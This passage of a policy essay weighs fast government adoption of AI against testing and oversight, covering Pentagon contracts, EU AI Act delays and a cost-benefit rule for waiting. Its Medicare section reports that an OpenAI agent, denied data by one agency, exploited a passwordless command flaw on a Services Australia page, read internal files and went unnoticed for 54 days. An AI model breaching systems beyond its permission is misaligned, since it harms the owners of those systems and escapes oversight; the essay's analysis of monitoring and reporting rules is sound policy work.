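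The reader also thought that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, which he considered well enough written but which the governor vetoed in 2024. Vaintrob thinks governments need both. The reader seems right about passing laws, since a legislature can restrict dangerous models without using AI itself. Vaintrob has a better case on enforcement, because inspectors may need AI to go through millions of records of what a company's agents did.

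Another objection was that government contracts speed up AI progress by giving AI companies more money. This effect is probably small. The Pentagon's four agreements from 2025 are worth up to $800 million, less than 1% of the roughly $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were reportedly earning by August 2026. The effect would be larger if Congress approved the $30 billion that the Pentagon wants for secure computers.

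Vaintrob's claim that gradual adoption is much safer than rapid adoption also drew doubt, because she offers no evidence for it. The claim is plausible only if someone measures the results along the way. Hospitals could have introduced Epic's first sepsis alert one ward at a time and still not noticed that it missed most cases.

### What does waiting achieve?

The best argument for delay is that it leaves time for testing. In 2025, after the Pentagon signed its agreements with the four AI companies, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. She called independent assessment "an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems". A supplier has a financial reason to overlook flaws and may not know how the customer will use its product. Epic's sepsis model,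 for example, performed much worse in tests by researchers at Michigan than in the company's own figures.

Khlaaf also considers general commercial models riskier for military use than models built for that purpose, partly because the supplier can change them. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI changed the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then began praising Hitler. A test before launch wouldn't have caught this, so a buyer has to test again after each change.

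She based her view of the four companies' models on public information and accepts that some research projects and experiments may not need such tests. Her argument is strongest for targeting and much weaker for a chatbot that drafts job descriptions. One drawback of long tests is that a model falls further behind the frontier each month.

A delay makes software safer only if someone uses the time to test it. Khlaaf said that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that another office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth included testing and evaluation, along with contracting and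 security approvals, among the barriers he was "blowing up".

An institution that waits can also learn from problems that others find. A hospital that waited until 2021 to adopt Epic's alert could have read the Michigan study first. This works only if another institution adopts the tool earlier and publishes the results, which armed forces rarely do.

### "Unilateral disarmament"

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 23 September 2026 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" to AI. He was rejecting calls for slower AI development, which had grown louder after Dario Amodei endorsed the idea earlier that month (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The Pentagon took the same position in May 2023, when its chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to a proposal for a six-month pause (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

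The argument also applies to military adoption. A rival doesn't have to wait for the Pentagon to finish its tests. If China's armed forces learned to find and strike targets faster than America's, the US couldn't catch up just by buying software when a war began. It would also need new doctrine and trained units, and according to Horowitz's theory, the difficulty of that reorganisation prolongs the first adopter's lead.

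But Stanley was talking about developing models, and that can slow down without slowing adoption. If American companies stopped improving their models, the Pentagon could still spend years integrating the ones it has. China could use such a pause to catch up on models. However, if Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI, the US has at least as much to fear from falling behind in integration.

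The argument is a weaker reason to skip testing. A system that picks the wrong targets gives an army no advantage, however early it arrives. Ukraine can tolerate failures when it tests cheap drones in combat, but a flaw in software that helps select 340 targets a day could kill many civilians before anyone noticed. If each side cuts its tests because it expects the other to, both end up with weapons they can't trust. Both might prefer to test properly, but neither can easily verify that the other is doing it.

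### The Medicare breach

How quickly a government can use AI, for example to process claims, is different from how quickly it can oversee AI, which means finding out what a company's models are doing and making the company stop. Using AI takes contracts, usable data and retrained staff, while oversight takes legal powers and people who can judge a model. An Australian case shows that progress in one may do little for the other.

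Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, says that the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency and turned to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could send commands to the server through a public statistics page without a password. It then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The data were aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

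OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips, which Services Australia staff checked once a day.

| Stage | Time | Could AI in government have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | Perhaps, if AI had been watching the server |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | No |
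| From the email until staff saw it | 1.5 days | Yes, but so could an ordinary alert |
| From then until staff confirmed the flaw | About 4 days | Probably |
| From then until the Prime Minister's office heard | About 4 days | No |

The government did not know about the breach for the first 83 of these 92 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

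AI monitoring the server might have detected an outsider listing files, but repairing or retiring the old portal would have prevented the breach. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that an official advisory, issued weeks before the breach, told agencies to do that kind of work first and said they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected. An audit had already found Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*.

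Defenders may need AI more than the advisory suggests. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found vulnerability and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is roughly right, staff who check an inbox once a day or take four days to confirm a flaw are too slow.

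Faster oversight would have helped more than faster use. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. A duty to report at once could have removed the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, the government would have had to require companies to monitor their agents as they run. OpenAI has since started monitoring its agents this way, and says this let it report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

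Australia had considered stricter rules before. In March 2025, a parliamentary committee advised agencies to "proceed with caution" in using AI, and expressed "very grave concern" about what would happen if the government didn't set up proper rules immediately (MLex, *Australian lawmakers express 'very grave concern' over public-sector AI use*, 2025). Later that year, the government dropped its plan for ten mandatory guardrails on AI (Region, 2026). It is unclear whether the guardrails would have covered an agent that OpenAI was using only internally.

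On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models go rogue. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) shows that the published recommendation is only for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. The recommendation sets no start date, and the government doesn't plan to pass the legislation until 2027.

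### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union moved to regulate AI before Australia did, then postponed some of its most important rules. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits. If our ministry were in the EU, the supplier of its claims software would have to document how the system works, control its risks and make sure people could oversee it. The ministry would have to assess how the software might affect claimants' rights.

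These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Six days before the first deadline, a new law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards tell companies how to show they comply, for example how to measure a system's accuracy. Several member states had also been late in choosing authorities to enforce the rules, and companies had lobbied for more time.

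More AI in government would have done little to shorten the delay. It could have helped experts draft the standards and sort through comments, but companies and national standards bodies still had to agree on them, and governments still had to appoint regulators. The delay is defensible because companies would otherwise have had to guess what the rules required. But it is 16 months long for uses like our ministry's. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold in that period, so the standards may not suit the systems they eventually apply to.

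The postponement could do more harm if European ministries adopt AI for casework faster, because it would affect more people before the new duties apply. Claimants would still have some protection, because EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by software.

### Which tasks reward early adoption?

Suppose an agency can start using a system now or test it for m months first. If the system would save b dollars a month, waiting costs bm. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw, q the probability that the tests catch it, and H the harm it would otherwise do. Then waiting is worthwhile if

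pqH > bm

Suppose a ministry's claims software would save $1 million a month but needs six months of tests, so waiting costs $6 million. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would wrongly deny people $200 million, and the tests would catch it half the time, they prevent $10 million of harm on average, so the ministry should wait. For a chatbot that drafts letters and saves as much, a flaw might do only $5 million of harm, because staff read the letters before sending them. The same tests would then prevent $250,000 of harm on average, far less than the $6 million cost of waiting. If nobody runs tests during the delay, waiting prevents no harm from either system.

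Early adoption helps most in security work. An agency that delays using AI to search its own code for flaws leaves them open to attackers who already have such tools, so delay does a lot of harm. A false alarm usually wastes only some staff time, provided the AI can't change anything by itself. Regulators should also start early with tools for testing models and reading incident reports, because they need practice before a crisis. Drafting and summarising are good early uses too, as long as somebody checks the results.

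Delaying adoption is most valuable where AI would act on its own and its mistakes would be hard to undo, as in refusing benefits or choosing targets. An army at war may have to accept more of this risk, because it loses soldiers while it waits.

A government can install a system before relying on it. Our ministry could run its claims software on real cases for six months while caseworkers decided them without seeing its proposals. It could then compare the proposals with the caseworkers' decisions and examine the claims where they differed. That would give the ministry most of the evidence it needs without putting anyone's benefits at risk, and its old records would be ready for the software if the software passed.
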